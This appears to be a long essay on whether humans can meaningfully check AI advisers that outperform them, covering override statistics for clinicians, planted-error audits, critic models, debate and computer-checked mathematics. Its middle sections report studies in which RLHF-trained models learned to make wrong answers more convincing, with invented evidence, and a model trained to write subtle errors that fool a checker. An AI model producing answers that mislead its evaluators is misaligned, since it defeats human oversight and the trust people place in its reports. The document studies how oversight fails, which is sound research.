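Yet this doctor is using her own judgment. She rejects wrong advice six times as often as right advice, which gives her a d′ of about 1.1. Her judgment isn't accurate enough to improve on an adviser that is right 98% of the time. To break even while catching 30% of the errors, she would have to reject no more than 6 of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 0.6%. She now rejects 49 correct recommendations to catch 6 wrong ones, so her independence is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more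 than eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

She could do better by rejecting advice only when she was almost certain it was wrong. Under the equal-spread model used earlier, if a miss and a false rejection were equally harmful, she would catch fewer than one error in 500 at her best threshold. If a miss did four times as much harm, she would catch about one in 20. A colleague who had stopped reading the recommendations would have almost the same catch rate. We therefore can't tell from a low catch rate whether a doctor has lost her judgment or sensibly trusts the adviser, and pressing this doctor to catch more errors would harm her patients.

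A doctor's trust in the adviser is sensible only if she has good reason to think it is better than she is, and her own work may not show her whether it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. They find out the correct answer only in some cases, depending on what they decided, and they don't experiment enough to learn the rest. With a track record of both the adviser's answers and the doctors' unaided ones, an auditor could check whether a doctor's trust follows that record. This is a different test of judgment from counting the mistakes she catches.

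### What the test can still measure

An adviser that is better on average may not be better at everything. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that mathematicians graded AI systems' answers to research problems, with widely varying results. A few solutions were correct and novel, while others were correct but strange or clunky. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which made unsafe or incorrect recommendations. These were particularly worrying for rare cancers and unusual patients, cases on which IBM had not trained the system adequately.

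Suppose the adviser's 20 errors include 11 among 100 unusual patients, and the doctor overrules it only for those patients. If she catches 6 of the 11 errors and rejects 5% of the 89 correct recommendations, she corrects the same six decisions as before but rejects only about four good ones instead of 49. The ordinary test therefore still works for tasks that people do about as well as the adviser, provided that the auditor scores those tasks separately and measures an unaided baseline for each. The doctor also needs to know which patients are unusual in the relevant way. The EDPS points out that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, so she cannot count on the adviser to identify these patients. Fewer tasks will be suitable if the adviser continues to improve.

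Another reply is that the person may know things the adviser does not, however capable it is. A nurse may have noticed that a patient cannot open the bottle, and a patient knows how much she fears a long recovery. A tester can write a reliable answer key from the patient's recorded wishes or from facts the staff have confirmed, then plant recommendations that ignore those wishes or facts. The test therefore still works for errors about local facts or the patient's goals, because the person can catch them without knowing more medicine than the adviser.

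A person's knowledge of her own aims does not protect her judgment about how to achieve them. If the adviser wrongly says that recovery from a catheter procedure takes longer than recovery from open surgery, a patient who knows she wants a short recovery will mistakenly choose open surgery. Her advantage in local facts may also narrow once the adviser has the same records and someone asks her what she wants.

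However much the adviser knows, a tester who cannot plant a subtle error can still run a minimum test of attention by planting a gross one, such as a dose 100 times too high. Bainbridge noted that operators identify catastrophic failures relatively easily. If each audit contains ten such doses, an attentive pharmacist who overlooks 1% of them would miss two or more in less than one audit in 200. Missing several is therefore strong evidence that a pharmacist is not reading the recommendations or cannot act on what she reads.

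Planted errors can also restore the motive to check. Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for each one a person corrects. In their model, a person who values each unit of pay equally puts in effort e = ρ·b, where ρ is the share of recommendations with planted errors and b is the bonus. With planted errors in 5% of recommendations and a bonus of 10 units, she catches half of them, at an average cost of 0.25 units per recommendation. Paying for accuracy alone took 50 units per correct result when 1% of the advice was wrong. The cost of the bonuses does not depend on the adviser's accuracy.

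Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Blocking the planted errors and telling staff about them afterwards, as a careful audit would, may reduce this risk. A more basic problem is that the model of Yin and colleagues assumes that a person who makes the maximum effort corrects every error. That is reasonable when the person is labelling pictures of cats. But when the adviser knows more than she does, she will miss some errors even if a bonus motivates her to look as hard as she can, because she lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

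## Experiments in which people check work they could not have produced

A person who could never have found an adviser's mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. Measuring how often this happens requires tasks that are too hard for the checkers but have reliable answers. Few tasks meet both conditions, so most experimenters instead restrict the checkers' time or information, for example by allowing three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that takes fifteen minutes to read. The results are direct evidence about people under those limits, but only indirect evidence about people who lack ability.

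### Answers trained to win approval

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The first model then learns to give answers that the second rates highly. If the raters miss some kinds of mistakes, the training rewards answers that contain them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They compared small models before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each of two tasks. In the reading task, 35 people saw which of two answers about a long passage a model had chosen, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge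 whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their answers afterward. The catch rates below cover questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. They count "unsure" as a catch, so they slightly overstate how often people caught mistakes.

| | Reading, trained on ratings for this task | Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | Programming |
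|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, before training | 59% | 53% | 70% |
| Wrong outputs caught, after training | 35% | 30% | 52% |
| Change in false rejections, as a share of all outputs | +5 points | −1 point | 0 points |

The last row is a calculation from other figures that Wen and colleagues report. It assumes that the share of right outputs stayed the same. Each extra wrong output that people accept then raises both their error rate and their approval rate. Each extra right output that they reject raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. So

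change in false rejections = ½ × (change in error rate − change in approval rate).

In programming, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and the approval rate by 14.3, so almost all the new errors were acceptances of incorrect programs. The students had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, because if they had only become more trusting, they would also have rejected fewer correct programs. In the first reading condition, people misjudged 58.5% of the outputs after training, which is worse than random guessing.

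The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the result. But these programs were harder to read, and even the wrong ones often passed the few simple tests the students thought of. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

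For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing these tests matched the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students' verdicts matched each other, but it only approximates human approval. When they rewarded correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had made wrong answers more misleading.

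They also tried an automatic detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. Success at catching planted flaws can therefore be a poor guide to success at catching natural ones, for software as well as for people.

### Critics that point out mistakes

One remedy is to give the person a *critic*, a model that lists possible faults in another model's output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find faults in short summaries of stories and articles. The writers of some summaries had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. People had no time limit but were instructed to read only as much of the original text as they needed.

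People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Those who also saw eight criticisms suggested by a model found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If these figures are accurate, the criticisms helped people find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed (18 of every 73).

The people who wrote the flawed summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73% of criticisms from people working alone and 71% from people with the critic. People with the critic made more criticisms, so false alarms increased even though the acceptance rate was almost the same. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. These summaries all contained a planted flaw, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people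 would wrongly reject a sound one.

The people in this experiment had the skills for the task, since they came from the same group that wrote summaries for the researchers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested reviewers closer to the limits of their knowledge. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

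They still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to criticise code. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to people writing short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular software libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs.

CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did, including reports of bugs that did not exist. In a second set of programs, where the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone. The assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The assisted reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. CriticGPT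 seems to have caught most of the bugs, while the reviewers rejected some of its false alarms.

People had more trouble finding the inserted bugs than the natural ones, though one might expect the reverse from a test limited to errors that the tester understands. But a reviewer had already caught the natural bugs once, and the contractors had tried to insert bugs that a critic would miss at least once in three attempts, so we can learn little from the comparison about natural bugs that nobody has found.

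CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In the other 76%, they either disagreed with the criticism or thought the problem less serious. In a separate check without a critic, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

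The critics did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems, where the contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair and could not run either one. McAleese and colleagues had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to get a correct one. The critic, which had only one attempt, could not spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

### Solutions written so that people can check them

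Bainbridge proposed that machines that outperform their operators should work by methods the operators can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried a similar approach with school arithmetic problems. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. Half the solutions from each model were wrong, so anyone who accepted every solution would have been right half the time.

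A model rewarded only for correct answers during training learned to solve more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those the model wrote before the training.

The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. In each round, they trained the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the larger model in two roles, writing right solutions that the checker would accept and wrong solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds, people judged the solutions from the first role faster and more accurately. By the end, people were as accurate on these solutions as they had been on the original model's, although the trained model solved far more problems. It still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues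 call this loss a "legibility tax".

In the second role, the model learned to make subtler mistakes. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The solution explains every step sensibly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The quotient is actually 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. In a pilot study, ten people caught fewer such mistakes in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed. A tester who needs realistic planted errors could use a model trained this way to write them.

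Another approach is *debate*, in which two advisers argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Kirchner and colleagues summarise three experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not make judges with little time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between models trained purely to persuade could help non-expert judges reach the right answer.

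Such experiments mostly use questions about a story, and the debaters support their answers with verified quotations from it. This helps the judge, because she can understand a quotation once she sees it. If two AI systems were arguing about a drug interaction, a pharmacist might read both sides' evidence in full and still not know which was right.

The exact rates in these experiments are a poor guide to today's systems because the models were much weaker. The finding that critics fail on very hard problems is probably out of date, since an AI-assisted review in 2026 found errors in FrontierMath that expert mathematicians had missed. Assistance still has mixed effects on people. A warning light based on other models' ratings improved physicians' scores, but a checklist did not help people catch more of a web agent's errors. The finding that correct answers can be hard to follow has a recent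 parallel in mathematics.

### Mathematics that a computer has checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model presented results on open mathematical questions. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without such a proof could contain errors.

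Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says its own internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

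In late November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. As with invented cases in court filings, we can't calculate a catch rate from the errors found so far. But OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so researchers can still track how many errors are found and how long each one takes to find.

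A Lean proof removes much of this uncertainty because Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from those axioms and definitions, unless Lean itself has a fault.

The theorem Lean certifies may not be the one people had in mind. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every number N there is a prime p such that p is greater than N *and* p + 2 is also prime. Suppose someone instead enters the statement that for every N there is a prime p such that *if* p is greater than N, then p + 2 is prime. Choosing p = 3 always works because 5 is prime, so the proof takes one line. Lean would be right to accept this proof, although it establishes nothing about twin primes.

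That mistake is in a single sentence, so a mathematician who could not follow a 200-page proof might well find it. She would also need to read the definitions behind the statement and check that the file does not assume an unproved claim as an axiom. A tester could measure how well mathematicians do this by changing one word in some correct formal statements and asking them which ones match the manuscript. Unlike most tests of people checking superior work, this one would have a reliable answer key.

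Lean also does not establish that a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had announced ten earlier results, which came with Lean versions (Willison, 2026). Scientific American reports that experts then found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

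In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists such problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. Although Bloom had missed them, he caught the mistake because he knew what his own label meant.

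Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that people also have to judge whether a result matters and what its assumptions are. That is difficult if they cannot understand the manuscript. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems, and Infobae quotes another mathematician who called some of the texts AI rubbish. These are individual reactions, and a third mathematician thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

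### Whose judgment an assisted catch shows

A mathematician might read past a mistake like the sign error, but if someone pointed to the line, she could quickly use her own knowledge to check whether the objection was right.

One of CriticGPT's comments works this way. A program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's address began with those characters. CriticGPT's criticism was that someone could give another folder a similar name. A reader who has never heard of this weakness can verify it with an example. The address "/safedir-old/notes" begins with the same characters but leads to a different folder.

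The critic's comments on an encryption program were much harder to assess. One comment was that the program used an unsafe name for a software library, and another was that it left out a step for detecting tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program was wrong. A reader who does not know the library cannot tell which, so if she corrects a real flaw only because the critic reported it, the catch is evidence of the critic's judgment rather than hers.

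Some critics offer only a verdict. Lee asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's most prominent new results, and it called the claim a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. A mathematician who dismissed the manuscript on that basis alone would be trusting one model over another. Even if the result later proved false, her dismissal would not show that she had judged the mathematics herself.

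A person can use their own judgment to catch a mistake even when the critic gives a verdict without reasons. When a red light made a physician look at a recommendation again, she had to find the fault herself. A tester therefore can't tell whose judgment a catch shows from the form of the criticism alone, and has to examine what the person does in response.

Experimenters can test reviewers' judgment by planting unfounded objections among the sound ones. Suppose two reviewers, Hana and Ivan, each see 20 sound objections and 20 unfounded ones, all in the same style and equally specific. Hana accepts 16 of the sound ones and 3 of the unfounded ones. Ivan accepts 18 of each. Ivan catches more errors with the critic's help, but he accepts sound and unfounded objections equally often, so Goldman's ratio for him is 1. Hana's ratio is more than 5, so her decisions depend on something besides the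 critic's assertions.

If she accepts more of the sound objections than of the false ones, the tester could show her similar objections without their reasons. If she can no longer tell sound objections from false ones, she was relying on the evidence the critic supplied. If she still can, she is probably able to find the evidence herself. As a further check, the tester could ask her to explain each objection she accepts, or to write a test that makes the program fail.

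People who act only on objections they can verify may miss some errors. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to identify the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. The results for code were more mixed. McAleese and colleagues trained a separate model only to classify whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where this model was most confidently wrong, critic models that wrote explanations still identified the bug about 54% of the time.

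A software company might therefore catch the most bugs by acting on unexplained warnings as well as explained ones. It should score the two kinds separately, because a reviewer who rejects a program over an unexplained warning has not judged the program herself, though she may have good reason to trust the critic's track record.
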